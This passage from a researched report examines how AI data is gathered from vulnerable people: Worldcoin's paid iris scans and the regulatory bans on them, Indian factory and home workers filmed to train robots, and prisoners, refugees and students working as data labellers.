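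The company twice tried to keep some form of payment. In March 2025 it proposed to move the tokens to a separate small app and release them gradually. It also wanted to change its legal basis from consent to fraud prevention, so that it would no longer matter whether the consent was valid. Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, rejected both changes because users would still be paid for their scans and the company itself had said that consent was the legal basis that protected users best. The board set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day the company failed to comply.

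In May the company proposed paying for referrals instead. A user would have their eyes scanned without payment, wait 24 hours and invite friends, then receive tokens when a friend was scanned. The authority's technical staff thought this was compatible with the ban because it broke the direct link between a person's scan and their reward. Sabbat disagreed because every payment would still depend on somebody's biometric data. The board upheld the ban on 6 August 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* records. The ban is provisional, and the board left it to the continuing inquiry to make the final decision on whether users' consent was valid.

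By then the company had stopped operating in Brazil, although it could lawfully have scanned people without paying them. It had told the authority that it could end payments there within about 45 days without endangering the business. Its departure suggests that it expected few Brazilians to agree to a scan just to get a World ID.

### Orders in other countries

Many other authorities have investigated the project, including those Sabbat mentions in France and Britain. A Gazeta do Amapá, a Brazilian newspaper, reported in early 2025 that scanning was suspended in Spain and Germany. The table lists the main orders outside Kenya and Brazil, some of which may have changed by late 2026 through appeals or new agreements.

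| Place | Date | Decision | Later position, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | March 2024 | Data protection agency ordered a temporary halt | Still suspended in early 2025 |
| Portugal | March 2024 | Regulator ordered a 90-day halt | The 90 days ended in June 2024 |
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | Privacy commissioner ordered scanning to stop | Unknown |
| South Korea | September 2024 | Privacy commission imposed a fine of about 1.1 billion won | Scanning could continue under conditions |
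| Germany (Bavaria) | December 2024 | Regulator required a proper deletion procedure | The company appealed |
| Indonesia | May 2025 | Ministry suspended the project's registration | Unknown |
| Colombia | October 2025 | Regulator ordered permanent closure | Unknown |
| Philippines | October 2025 | Privacy commission ordered a halt | Unknown |
| Thailand | November 2025 | Regulator ordered a halt and deletion of data | Unknown |

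Poorer countries were at least as strict as richer ones. Kenya suspended the project seven months before Spain did, and Colombia ordered it to close permanently, while South Korea let it continue. But most of these orders came after the company had scanned large numbers of people. Kenya's suspension came more than two years after the first scans there, which gave the company enough time to finish its test phase.

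### Does payment invalidate a poor person's consent?

The Kenyan and Brazilian decisions rest on an argument that can be set out in four steps:

1. Consent to a biometric scan is valid only if the person gives it freely and understands it.
2. A person in urgent need can't freely refuse money that would meet that need.
3. Many of the people Worldcoin scanned were in urgent need and came for the money.
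4. Their consent was therefore invalid.

The second step is the most controversial. Someone who turns down $50 for a scan is no worse off than before, unlike someone who refuses a robber. If need alone made agreements void, many employment contracts in Nairobi would be void too. Banning the payment also removes an option that people may have good reasons to want, and assuming that poor people can't weigh the risk for themselves can be paternalistic.

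Supporters of a ban can answer that a worker can leave a bad job, while nobody can replace their irises. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people should be paid nothing. It could equally justify a waiting period, a clear explanation or an enforceable right to have the data deleted. The same choice arises when robot developers pay people to film their work and homes.

A ban on payment can also be unfair. Brazil's order would have let the company collect irises for free, so people would have given up the same privacy for nothing. The company left instead, which protected people who would have come only for the money but also meant they weren't paid.

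Some critics object that the payment was too large to refuse, and others that it was too small for what the data is worth. Both can be right, because a family may need fifty dollars to eat this week even if that is a small part of the data's value to the company. But the two objections call for opposite remedies, since raising the payment to make it fairer would also make it harder to refuse.

Neither authority had good enough evidence for the third step. The locations of the Brazilian scanning points suggest that Worldcoin was reaching poor people, but nobody surveyed users to find out how many were desperate. The company also recruited on university campuses, where some people were probably just curious.

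The requirement that people understand what they are agreeing to is much easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on how poor they are. A man who thinks he is queuing for charity has not agreed to train a neural network, whether he gets $50 or nothing. The Kenyan and Brazilian decisions are most convincing where they deal with missing information and combined purposes. Payment makes those failures worse, since people who need the money have less reason to ask questions, but payment alone does not obviously invalidate consent.

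### American cities and banks

In May 2025, the month of the Kenyan judgment, World opened in six American cities. The United States has no general federal privacy law, although Illinois and a few other states regulate biometric data. World therefore expanded to people who were much richer than those in Kenya or Brazil but had no stronger legal protection.

World has also begun to sell its service to employers. On 18 October 2026 it launched a package for banks and other financial firms, including a tool that lets people on Zoom calls check that the other participants are human. Abrams (2026) notes in *World launches World ID suite for banks* that the company named investment firms such as Bain Capital among its partners, but no bank that uses the product. Some of these partners have a stake in World's success. Torpey found that Pantera Capital and Bain Capital's crypto arm had bought the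 project's tokens.

World has offered to put Orbs in its clients' offices. An analyst who doesn't need $50 may still need her job, and if a poor person can't freely refuse money, the analyst probably can't freely refuse an employer who wants her scanned. She is otherwise better placed than the villagers in Gunungguruh were, because she can find out what the company does with her data and probably has easier access to a lawyer.

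Companies elsewhere may soon ask for the same proof. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). A World ID shows only that an Orb once scanned someone's eyes. In 2023, Fortune reported a black market in World IDs, similar to the later trade in Outlier accounts. Worldcoin said it had improved its security.

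### The four questions

Worldcoin began scanning irises in places where data protection was weak. Indonesia had no general data protection law in December 2021, and Kenya had one, but its regulator did not yet know about the project. The German company was subject to strict European rules at home, which makes the test phase one of the better examples of ethics dumping. But no known document shows that the company chose these countries for their weak regulation.

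Worldcoin stopped scanning irises in Kenya when the government suspended the scans, and in Brazil when the regulator banned payment for them. These are clearer responses to enforcement than anything in the Venezuelan or Remotasks cases. But stopping in those countries doesn't show that Worldcoin moved its work elsewhere.

There is little sign that scanning moved to weaker regulators after Kenya suspended it. The project already had Orbs in Europe and North America by its 2023 launch, before the suspension. It entered Brazil more than a year after the suspension, and the regulator there acted within three months. The American expansion is the best evidence of a move toward looser law, but the United States is also the company's home and a huge market for identity checks.

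Low cost explains much of the early pattern, because a given payment attracts more people where incomes are low. The company may also have wanted varied eyes and faces to train its software, which would explain why it tested in many countries but not why most of them were poor, since London or Los Angeles could have supplied that variety. Weak oversight probably mattered mainly because it let the company scan people for months before anyone asked for an impact assessment.

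## India: factory and home workers filmed to train robots

Robot developers need video of people's hands at work, and in 2026 companies were collecting a lot of it in India. Some Indians film their own housework for a little over $2 an hour and know what the video is for. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of others wear cameras on factory floors, many without extra pay or an explanation.

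India's main consent rules don't take effect until May 2027, so this work clearly began there while protection was weak. It is harder to show that the work moved to India from elsewhere, because Americans are filming the same chores.

### Why robot developers want this video

Chatbots were trained on text that was already online, but no comparable collection of recorded hand movements exists. To record them, a person can steer a robot by remote control or do a task with a device that mimics the robot's gripper. Both methods produce good data but are slow and expensive. Simulation is cheaper, but simulated cloth doesn't weigh, fold or slip quite like real cloth.

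Spandan Roy, a roboticist in Hyderabad, told the Indian news site Scroll that researchers film a person doing a task, note how the objects and finger joints move, and train the robot on those records. Egocentric video is a compromise because it doesn't capture touch. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* explains that vision alone can't reveal the physical forces a robot has to master, so developers also need other data.

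Scroll cites an estimate that robotics laboratories will spend $1.5 billion to $50 billion over two to three years on 100 million to 1 billion hours of footage, or $15 to $50 per hour of footage. Instawork, a San Francisco staffing company that sells such data, told Business Today (2026) that the industry collected about 100,000 hours in 2024 and a million in 2025. It also said that 20 million hours would be less than 0.04 percent of what researchers think they need, which implies a need of more than 50 billion hours. Instawork profits from the shortage, so this figure deserves some suspicion.

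### From the worker's forehead to the laboratory

In late 2025, the American start-up Build AI released *Egocentric-10K*, a dataset of 10,000 hours of video from 2,138 workers in 85 factories. The average worker contributed a little under five hours. The head-mounted camera records a 128-degree view at 30 frames a second. The dataset has 192,900 silent clips, most of them about three minutes long, and each is labeled with a factory number and a worker number. On the dataset's page, Build AI doesn't name the factories or the country, or say what it told or paid the workers.

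Anyone who shares their contact details can download the videos. The Apache 2.0 licence lets them use the footage commercially without asking Build AI or the workers. At $15 to $50 per hour of footage, the average worker's videos would be worth about $70 to $234, but Build AI released them for free.

Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* has ten times as many hours of video as the company's earlier collection, at a much lower resolution. According to *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping Robotics and AI in 2026*, a blog post by the annotation company Labellerr, the workers filmed for it were in Southeast Asia. If that is right, the larger collection contains little or no footage from India.

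Footage that isn't given away can pass through several companies. Qanat Consulting Services collects recordings from about 2,000 people in southern India and supplies roughly a dozen larger data firms, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). One of those firms is Objectways, which has offices in India and the United States. It works with Encord, another data company, whose clients include robotics laboratories, according to an article that Infinity Compliance reposted.

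Workers also have to label the video, which costs far more than recording it. The Star's *Where AI is creating jobs for humans* (2026) reports that 200 Objectways employees can process 70 hours of footage a day, while clients send 1,000. Keeping up would take nearly 2,900 people, more than the company's entire staff. Its entry-level office workers earn $210 to $260 a month. At 25 working days a month, labelling an hour of video costs roughly $24 to $30 in wages, about ten times what Objectways pays someone to film it. The footage in these figures comes from robots and self-driving cars, and first-person video may be quicker or slower to label.

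### Egolab's cameras in two garment factories

Two Indian teenagers founded Egolab.AI in January 2026, and Build AI bought it in March. Build AI had already published both datasets by then, so neither can include Egolab's footage.

Egolab offered factory owners a free "labour efficiency report" in return for letting it film their workers. In a sample report that Scroll saw, Egolab calculated that employees were idle for 2.2 hours a day, at a cost to the owner of 33,000 rupees (about $345). It also noted that people had gathered near one camera wearer between 2:00 and 3:30 p.m.

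*AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (The India Forum, 2026) is a republished investigation by the British news site openDemocracy, whose reporter interviewed 20 workers at two garment factories near Delhi. One is run by Pearl Apparel, which has 500 to 600 workers. The other is run by Pearl Global Industries, an unconnected multinational that employs more than 30,000 people and supplies Zara, Gap and Primark. Both companies had workers wear Egolab's cameras for about two weeks in late March and early April.

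None of the 20 had been told why they were being filmed. Human resources staff at Pearl Apparel claimed that clients would see the quality of the work and place more orders, which would raise everyone's pay. One HR manager there admitted that senior management hadn't shared the purpose, so staff had told workers the cameras were for "training other workers in the future". At Pearl Global, a supervisor told a tailor that the footage was for "training" without saying who or what. The camera teams spoke of "output and time calculation".

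The workers received only a carton of mango drink, while the factories received the efficiency reports. Neither investigation found a cash payment to the factories. Elsewhere, collectors did pay factories, while workers reported getting nothing extra, according to GoodElectronics' summary of a June 2026 Guardian investigation. The collectors responded that they had management's permission and compensated the businesses.

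Egolab stated in its company documents that workers opt in voluntarily and can withdraw at any time. Workers at Pearl Global told Scroll that nobody had obtained their spoken or written consent. Arnav Kabra, Egolab's head of business operations, replied that the company had taken consent "in our own way" but didn't explain what that was. Egolab, Build AI and the two factory owners did not answer openDemocracy's questions.

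### How the workers found out and resisted

At Pearl Apparel, a young tailor whom openDemocracy calls Ankush Yadav suspected that the cameras were for AI. He and his friends prised them open, put the memory cards into their phones and found three-minute clips that showed their hands and recorded everything they had said. Egolab claims it blurs faces and mutes voices before passing footage on, but even if it does, someone at Egolab could have listened first.

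The headsets grew hot and gave people headaches. Workers took them off to go to the toilet and didn't put them back on, or kept removing them so that the footage would be useless. One worker, Veena Devi, said her supervisor repeatedly told her to put hers back on. Senior managers phoned to complain that the productivity analysis would fail. One manager said nobody wore the camera for a full eight-hour shift.

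Meanwhile, strikes over wages and the price of cooking gas spread through the industrial belt around Delhi. At Pearl Global, more than a thousand people refused to enter the factory. The company agreed to pay the new minimum wage, which the state government had raised by 35 percent. Filming resumed for a day or two and then stopped.

The strikes were about pay, and it isn't clear what ended the filming. A video of the tailors in their headsets had gone viral in early April, and India's oldest trade union condemned the practice, according to Arab News' *Viral video sparks worry over Indian workers training their own replacements* (2026). The workers' refusals probably also mattered, because footage full of gaps is of little use to a robot developer or a manager tracking idle time.

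### Paid recording at home

Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, a 25-year-old housewife in Chennai, straps a smartphone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes for Objectways. An app gives a loud "hands not detected" alert when she films badly. She earns 250 rupees an hour and asked AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, who else would pay that "just for doing housework". She knows that the recordings train robots and said she might get one herself one day.

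After the April pay rise, a tailor at Pearl Global earned 18,500 rupees a month for working eight hours a day, six days a week, or about 89 rupees an hour. Filmed housework pays nearly three times as much, but Objectways pays home workers only for usable footage. At its rate of $2.50 an hour, someone who records for three hours and has one of them rejected earns about $1.67 per hour recorded.

Objectways also collects footage in textile factories in Karur, the southern city where it has its main Indian offices. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who was packing aprons at one of these factories, Texworth, while wearing a GoPro on her head for the third time. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said. She learned the purpose of the filming from NPR. After ten years at the factory, she earns $90 a month, as much as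 a home worker gets for 36 hours of usable footage.

Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, told AFP that some jobs are "supposed to be taken over" so that people can do better things. He told NPR that robots would cost more than human workers in India, and that his Indian clients want robots for jobs that are hard to fill, such as tapping rubber or dusting remote solar panels. He may be right about the economics, but neither argument justifies keeping Kirubakaran uninformed.

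Instawork pays shopkeepers and tailors in a Bengaluru market to wear cameras for around five hours a day. They know they are being paid for the footage, but they have no written contracts, and some told a reporter that the payment terms changed within days (Kava, in *In a Bengaluru market, vendors hired to train AI systems*).

### Consent when an employer asks

To refuse, Devi would have had to defy a supervisor with power over her job, whereas someone queuing for an Orb could walk away and lose only the tokens. Fewer than one in five factory employees in India have a written contract, and most of the Pearl Global workers whom Scroll met were migrants from poor states who were Muslim, Dalit or from other disadvantaged castes, so they had good reason to avoid trouble. Paying them for the footage would have been fairer, but it wouldn't have reduced the risk of refusing.

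Paying a tailor for a day's work doesn't obviously give her employer the right to sell a record of her skill to a company that hopes to build her replacement. An employer could reasonably defend some monitoring on the grounds that it directs employees' work without asking for consent to each instruction, and that many factories already have cameras on the wall. But Sonu Kumar, a tailor at Pearl Global, said he would have preferred not to wear the camera if he had known it was for training a robot.

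The workers could not have given informed consent, even if they were free to refuse, because neither they nor the managers who asked them knew the purpose of the filming.

### Bystanders and later buyers

Head-mounted cameras also film people who never agreed to take part. *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) describes a grocer whose headband camera records customers passing money across the counter. The grocer is paid for this, but the customers may not notice the camera. Home recordings can also capture relatives and children.

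The person wearing the camera sometimes has the least say. Pronto, a home-services company, films domestic workers in customers' houses. The Human Rights Research Center found that Pronto's data privacy rules all concern the customer and hardly mention the worker. India's IT ministry is examining the company's practices. The law on covert filming in public is also unclear. Meta and an Instagram creator received a legal notice for 20.5 million rupees (about $215,000) after an encounter in a Delhi café, according to Hindustan Times' *Can you be filmed without knowing it?* (2026).

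Selling or publishing footage makes consent nearly impossible to withdraw. If a worker in Egocentric-10K changed her mind, Build AI could delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's computers. Human Archive restricts access to *Ego500*, its 500-hour collection, by reviewing each request and requiring a separate paid licence for commercial use, so it can at least keep track of who has the data. But controlling access doesn't guarantee that the original consent was valid. India's IT ministry is investigating how Human Archive obtained consent from gig workers, according to OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026).

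Astha Kapoor, who co-founded the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, thinks individual consent is the wrong approach. If a robot learns to sew from two thousand willing tailors, it threatens the jobs of millions who were never asked. Kapoor wants workers to have collective rights over such data. Those rights would address this harm, which individual consent can't prevent, but they would also let a group stop someone like Sriramyachandra from taking work she wants.

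### India's data protection law in December 2026

India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. When the act is fully in force, a company that relies on consent will have to tell people what data it collects and why. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unconditional, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025, and they take effect in three stages:

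- **November 2025:** the act's definitions and the legal basis for a Data Protection Board.
- **13 November 2026:** registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asks whether the Board is ready for them.
- **13 May 2027:** the main duties of companies, and the penalties for breaking them, according to Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*.

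Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) reported that the Board had no chairperson or members on 14 November 2026, although the ministry had invited applications in May. Kirubakaran therefore can't yet use the act to demand an explanation, and the Board has nobody to hear her complaint. Egolab claimed in its documents to comply with the act, but the relevant parts weren't in force at the time.

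Even in 2027 the act may protect factory workers less than people at home, because it lets employers use some personal data without consent "for the purposes of employment". But Saruparia and Kachhawaha (2026) argue in *Why Employment Surveillance Clauses Are Void, Not Just Risky, Under DPDP Regime* that the broad monitoring clauses now common in Indian contracts will be void. Producing an efficiency report might still count as an employment purpose, but selling footage to a robotics laboratory almost certainly doesn't. Egolab's cameras served both purposes at once, so a factory could claim it was filming for efficiency reports when the footage was also being sold.

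It is also unclear whether the footage is personal data. Kapoor believes video of anonymous hands falls outside the law. But Egolab's staff wrote down each camera's serial number next to the worker's factory ID, and the cameras recorded voices, so Egolab could at first have identified people. If it then muted the sound, blurred the faces and destroyed the list of serial numbers and IDs, a buyer might hold footage that the act doesn't cover.

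### What the same footage costs elsewhere

Companies in the United States also pay people to film chores. Claru's *Household Chores Video Capture* (2026) offers $15 an hour, and micro1's *Remote Household Task Video Contributor (Selected US States Only)* offers $10 to $14. DoorDash has launched an app that pays its couriers in some markets to film themselves washing dishes or folding clothes, according to Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash's New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026). Objectways also pays Americans because its American clients want footage of American homes. A robot that learned to grip the steel plates many Indians use could break a ceramic plate.

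Pay can differ as much between companies as between countries. Humanoid.guide's *Gig Workforce Emerges to Train Humanoid Robots* reports second-hand that micro1 pays around $15 an hour in India, Kenya, Brazil and the Philippines. That would be six times what Objectways pays in India and slightly more than micro1 advertises in the United States.

The only pay figure for China comes from Live in the Future, which estimates that the robot maker AgiBot pays its operators about $6 an hour, compared with $25 to $35 for similar jobs in the United States. The operators steer robots, so their pay isn't directly comparable with that of someone filming her kitchen.

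| Place | Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| India, Pearl factories | Wearing a camera during a normal shift | Nothing beyond wages |
| India, Objectways | Filming chores at home | $2.50 for usable footage |
| India, micro1 | Filming chores at home | About $15 |
| United States, micro1 | Filming chores at home | $10–14 |
| United States, Claru | Filming chores at home | $15 |
| China, AgiBot | Operating robots | About $6 (estimate) |

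The clearest European example is *IndEgo* (2025), a research project from Germany's Fraunhofer IPK institute. It contains about 197 hours of first-person video of assembly, repair, woodworking and other industrial tasks, a fiftieth as much as Egocentric-10K. Humyn Labs, a company in Bengaluru, also collects data in Europe, but no European price is available. Factories in Singapore had not taken up filming workers to train robots by July 2026, according to eWeek's *Singapore's Robot Boom Has a Worker Data Problem* (2026).

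If laboratories pay $15 for an hour of footage, a data firm that pays an American $15 to record it has nothing left for its other costs. A firm that pays an Indian $2.50 has $12.50 left, and one that gives a factory an automated report in exchange for the footage keeps almost all of the $15. Low wages are enough to explain why firms recruit home workers in India, but factory footage is cheap because employers can tell workers to wear a camera without paying them for it.

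### The four questions

The filming of workers spread in India while protection was weak. Objectways noticed the demand for footage in mid-2025, two years before the main consent rules were due to take effect.

No authority is known to have ordered a company to stop filming. The filming at the two Pearl companies ended after workers resisted, but it continued elsewhere in India. AFP saw eight people wearing cameras in a Karur factory that May, and Kirubakaran was still wearing one when NPR visited in the autumn.

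No evidence shows that companies filmed American or European factories on a large scale before moving to India, and paid home recording is also growing in the United States. Indian factory workers are less protected than German ones, whose works councils have a say over monitoring equipment. The contrast with the United States is less clear, since American employers also have wide freedom to film their staff.

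Causes other than weak protection explain much of the pattern. India has low wages and an enormous manufacturing workforce. Personal connections also mattered. Shankar set up Objectways in his home town, and one of Egolab's founders comes from Ichalkaranji, where a textile company was among the first to use Egolab's cameras. Weak protection explains the unpaid filming in factories better than it explains the paid recording at home.

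A better test will come in May 2027. If data firms then move factory filming from India to a country with looser rules but keep home recording in India, enforcement will be the likely reason. Pearl Global already has factories in Bangladesh, Vietnam, Indonesia and Guatemala.

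## Prisoners, refugees and students as data workers

Two start-ups in Finland have had prisoners label their data. Because Finland has strong labour law, this is the clearest example of data work going to a weakly protected group rather than a weakly protected country.

Prisoners, refugees and students may be badly paid, have little legal standing to complain, or have no other way to earn money. These problems often occur together but call for different remedies. A prisoner can't look for a better job elsewhere, even with well-defined rights, whereas a student may be free to quit without having a contract.

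### Why Finnish start-ups turned to prisons

Vainu, a start-up in Helsinki, sells company data to sales teams. Its software reads Finnish news articles and has to work out, for instance, whether "Nokia" means the company, the town or a phone. *Prisoners Training AI* (Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein, 2022) reports that Vainu bought labels on Amazon Mechanical Turk but couldn't find enough Finnish speakers there. Machine translation into English introduced too many errors. Interns had labelled some Finnish text, but Vainu wanted a larger and steadier supply of labels.

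*Finland Is Using Inmates to Help a Start-Up Train Its Artificial Intelligence* (Newcomb, 2019) reports that in early 2019 Vainu began sending labeling work to closed prisons in Helsinki and Turku, which had 10 workstations between them. A few dozen prisoners took part over 15 months. Vainu found their labels better than those it usually got from Mechanical Turk.

This work stayed in Finland because it needed Finnish speakers, but about five million people speak Finnish, so language doesn't explain why prisoners did it. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein point out that welfare benefits make badly paid click work unattractive to Finns outside prison. In late 2020 Vainu was offering $0.36 on Mechanical Turk for labelling a business article. At that rate, a worker would have to label one about every 86 seconds to earn $15 an hour. The prison service charged Vainu by the task, at prices in the usual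 range for click work.

Vainu's representatives said cost mattered less than having many workers available whenever the software got stuck. Employers normally have to pay for this availability, but Vainu paid only for finished tasks, and the prisoners had plenty of spare time.

Finnish prisons had their own reasons to welcome the project. They had been losing contracts to cheaper workers abroad, but most of those workers can't read Finnish.

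### Pay and choice in the prisons

The prison service expects people in closed wards to take part in some activity, such as work, a course or a rehabilitation programme. Prisoners could turn down labelling and choose another activity. Labelling paid €4.62 a day, the higher of the two allowances set by law, but some other activities paid the same.

Officials introduced labelling first in a women's ward of a mostly male prison. They also thought it would suit young prisoners and people in isolation, who often couldn't join the workshops. These prisoners had few alternatives, even by prison standards. The officials seem to have sincerely wanted to give them something better to do. Choosing them would be troubling if the main aim had been to supply Vainu.

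The project ended in the summer of 2020, when new managers at Vainu decided it wasn't part of the company's core business. Prison officials tried to persuade them to continue it.

A second start-up, Metroc, signed an agreement with the prison service in 2022. Its founder, Jussi Virnala, had once been a summer trainee at the justice ministry and phoned a contact. The Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *Development of artificial intelligence to be started in prisons* announced 12 workstations in four prisons. Prisoners would read documents about building projects and answer questions such as whether a text included an approved building permit.

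*Prisoners in Finland are being employed as data labellers* (Min, 2024) quotes a participant called Robin, who first received €3 a day and later €4.62. A session typically lasts three hours, so the higher rate comes to €1.54 an hour (about $1.70). That is below the Mechanical Turk median of $2 an hour that Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein cite. Pia Puolakka of the prison service called the pay fair because other prison work pays the same and prisoners don't have to buy food or pay rent.

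Robin found the work boring and did it "to pass the time and to get money", but said it gave the day some rhythm. The prison service passed on the questions and translated the answers, so Robin's account is hardly independent.

### Does labelling help prisoners after release?

Prison officials defend the work as rehabilitation. Many people in closed wards struggle with reading and concentration and have barely used a computer, and labelling gives them practice at all three. One counsellor told Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein that traditional prison jobs, such as putting screws in boxes, let you "check your brain at the door". Staff also told them about a woman with no computer experience who came to enjoy reading the articles. According to the Prison and Probation Service of Finland's *University of Helsinki starts research on prisoners train artificial intelligence*, some of Metroc's participants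 later finished a university course on AI.

These stories are encouraging, but they all take place inside prison. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein concluded that Vainu's project was too short to settle whether such work is worthwhile, and no published figures show how many of Metroc's participants found jobs or reoffended. The start-ups came to the prisons because it was hard to get other Finns to do annotation cheaply, so few participants are likely to make a living from it. Officials have the more modest hope that people will leave prison able to use a computer, and labelling may well help with that.

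Critics worry more about where the practice could lead. A Human Rights Watch researcher asked what would stop companies from sending traumatic material to prisoners next. In *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?*, Lehtiniemi answers that prisons already have rules against handling dangerous substances, and that similar rules would keep out harmful content. Oğuz Alyanak of Fairwork told Min that a strictly regulated environment can also keep problems at work out of public view. Lehtiniemi's answer is convincing for Finland, where the prison service checked the material and the computers, but it would be much less reassuring in a country whose prisons treat work as punishment.

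Sources on the Finnish projects include academic interviews, official announcements and press reports, but few contain prisoners' own accounts. It is unclear whether labelling continues in 2026. The Prison and Probation Service of Finland's sustainability report, *Rikosseuraamuslaitoksen vastuullisuus- ja kestävyysraportti 2024* (2025), states that closed prisons had more inmates than places and that, to save money, the service had stopped extending its system of cell computers. Järveläinen and Rantanen (2026), in *Digital Inclusion in Finnish Smart Prison*, also found that the expansion had stalled. Officials had hoped to move labelling into the cells, but this now looks unlikely in most prisons.

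### Refugees hired through aid programmes

Some organisations choose vulnerable workers in order to help them. Humans in the Loop, which combines a company with a charitable foundation, says it has given remote annotation work to more than 1,000 people affected by conflict in 12 countries, including Syria, Lebanon, Ukraine and Portugal. The foundation also teaches English and computer skills. Humans in the Loop seeks out refugees, whereas Venezuelan migrants mostly found the annotation platforms themselves.

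A Syrian refugee who has worked for the organisation in Lebanon since 2022 gives a more mixed account in Data Workers' Inquiry's *If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks*. They call digital work extremely valuable because the Lebanese government enforces strict labour regulations and many refugees are unemployed. Enforcement seems to weaken these workers' position, since the rules restrict the other jobs they can take. Refugees can refuse an annotation task, but the title suggests that this freedom is of little use to someone with no other job.

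Refugees in Portugal are probably in a better position. People with refugee status in the European Union can legally take other jobs, though they may lack the language or the right qualifications. No hourly pay figure is available for Humans in the Loop, so it is hard to tell whether its clients pay a fair price.

There is little evidence on what refugees do after annotation. SciDev.Net's *Human-led AI opens new tech jobs* describes a refugee named Achiech who found remote coding work through Na'amal, another social enterprise. She said most refugees "don't have the education or the skills required for high-end jobs", so her success may be unusual. The figure of 1,000 jobs is the organisation's own count, and it doesn't measure how many people later found better work. UNDP, ILO and UNHCR don't treat access to work as enough, and their *Emerging practices to improve access to and working conditions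 on digital labour* (2024) also covers refugees' conditions on the platforms.

### Chinese students who label data to graduate

Vocational students in China may have less choice than the Finnish prisoners. *China's AI boom depends on an army of exploited student interns* (Zhou and Chen, 2023) found that some schools required students to do annotation work to graduate and often kept part of their earnings. Xia Bingqing, a researcher in Shanghai, interviewed students who had done such internships in 2018 and 2019. Rest of World reported that some were unpaid and others got 0.2 yuan (three cents) for each box they drew around an object, before any share the school took.

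The most serious allegation comes from Jiuquan, a city in the poor province of Gansu, where the search company Baidu set up an annotation centre with a vocational school. In 2022 a student wrote on the mayor's online message board that the school was forcing more than 160 students to label data for Baidu or lose their degrees. Baidu replied that it was unaware of this and that it urged its suppliers to respect workers' rights, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alleged exploitation of student interns in AI industry raises human rights concerns*.

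The students' legal position may help explain why they used a message board. Interns in China usually count as students rather than employees, and the school that would hear a student's complaint also decides whether she graduates.

Schools advertise the internships as a way to learn about AI and improve career prospects. Many students told Xia the work felt more like manual labour. No published figures show how many went on to better jobs in the industry.

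Some accounts are more positive. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, described hundreds of students in Guizhou who labelled photos and speech after class, and called the work a boon to their impoverished families. Paid work after class is different from an internship that a student must finish to graduate, and both may be common. Sixth Tone's *Behind China's AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers* presents annotation as a way to reduce rural poverty, which helps explain why local governments support it. Jiuquan, for example, gave Baidu 30 million yuan ($4.1 million).

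As in Finland, the reasons for keeping data work in the country don't explain why students do it in China. Chinese and American developers rely largely on separate annotation industries (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, *Global data empires*, 2025), but Chinese companies could still have hired adults on ordinary contracts. They probably used students partly because factories had already shown how to do it. For *Intern Labor in China*, Chan interviewed 38 student interns at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn in 2011 and 2012, when the company ran the world's largest internship programme.

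Evidence of compulsory annotation comes mostly from one news investigation and Xia's interviews, which are now seven or eight years old. The number of students still made to annotate data in 2026 is unknown.

### Kenyan students on WhatsApp

Chinese companies also recruit students abroad. *The Hidden Kenyan Workers Training China's AI Models* (Dosunmu and Waithira, 2025) describes a worker in Nairobi called Ken, who was replaying short videos at 3 a.m. to decide whether each was in slow motion. Many people doing this work are students, and some earn about 45 cents an hour.

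According to The Decoder, the recruiters offer students no contracts and pay them through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service. American companies typically use formal outsourcing firms, so their workers know who employs them, whereas a student in a WhatsApp group may know only the phone number of the person handing out tasks. The students are free to leave, but The Decoder puts youth unemployment at 67 percent in July 2025, and many feel they have to accept the terms.

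Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, said in AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that the law wasn't holding foreign companies accountable, and that "naming and shaming" mattered most. A student who can't identify the company has little use for a lawsuit or a public campaign. The organisers' account is missing for much the same reason.

This example comes from a single investigation, and The Decoder's summary of it is not independent confirmation. Kenya was still drafting rules for such work when the investigation was published.

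### How the groups' problems differ

| Group | Pay | Legal standing to complain | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish prisoners | Up to €4.62 a day | Strong general rights, but no claim to an ordinary wage | Other prison activities |
| Syrian refugees in Lebanon | No figure available | Probably weak | Few jobs open to refugees |
| Chinese interns | Nothing, or 0.2 yuan a box | Weak, because the school controls the degree | Few until they graduate |
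| Kenyan students | As little as 45 cents an hour | Very weak without a contract or a known employer | Free to quit, but few jobs |

Kenyan students would gain most from a contract that named the client, while Chinese interns would gain most from a right to refuse annotation work and still graduate. Higher pay for labelling could have a drawback in Finnish prisons, because prisoners might choose the work over a course or treatment programme that paid far less but that they needed more.

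### The four questions

All four groups were poorly protected in some respect before they began annotating data. Finnish law already gave prisoners a small allowance instead of a wage, and Chinese factories were using student interns long before there was demand for labelled street scenes.

No authority is reported to have stopped prisoners, refugees or students from annotating data, so it is unknown whether the work would have moved elsewhere if one had. Vainu ended its prison project, but for business reasons.

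Vainu also provides the best evidence of a company choosing a less protected group within one country. It had considered using agency staff for its Finnish labels, and they would have had a much stronger claim to a normal wage than the prisoners. The prisoners were better protected in other ways, since officials checked what they read and kept their sessions short. Humans in the Loop planned to hire refugees from the start, so the refugees didn't replace better-protected workers. In China and Kenya, it isn't clear who would otherwise have done the students' work.

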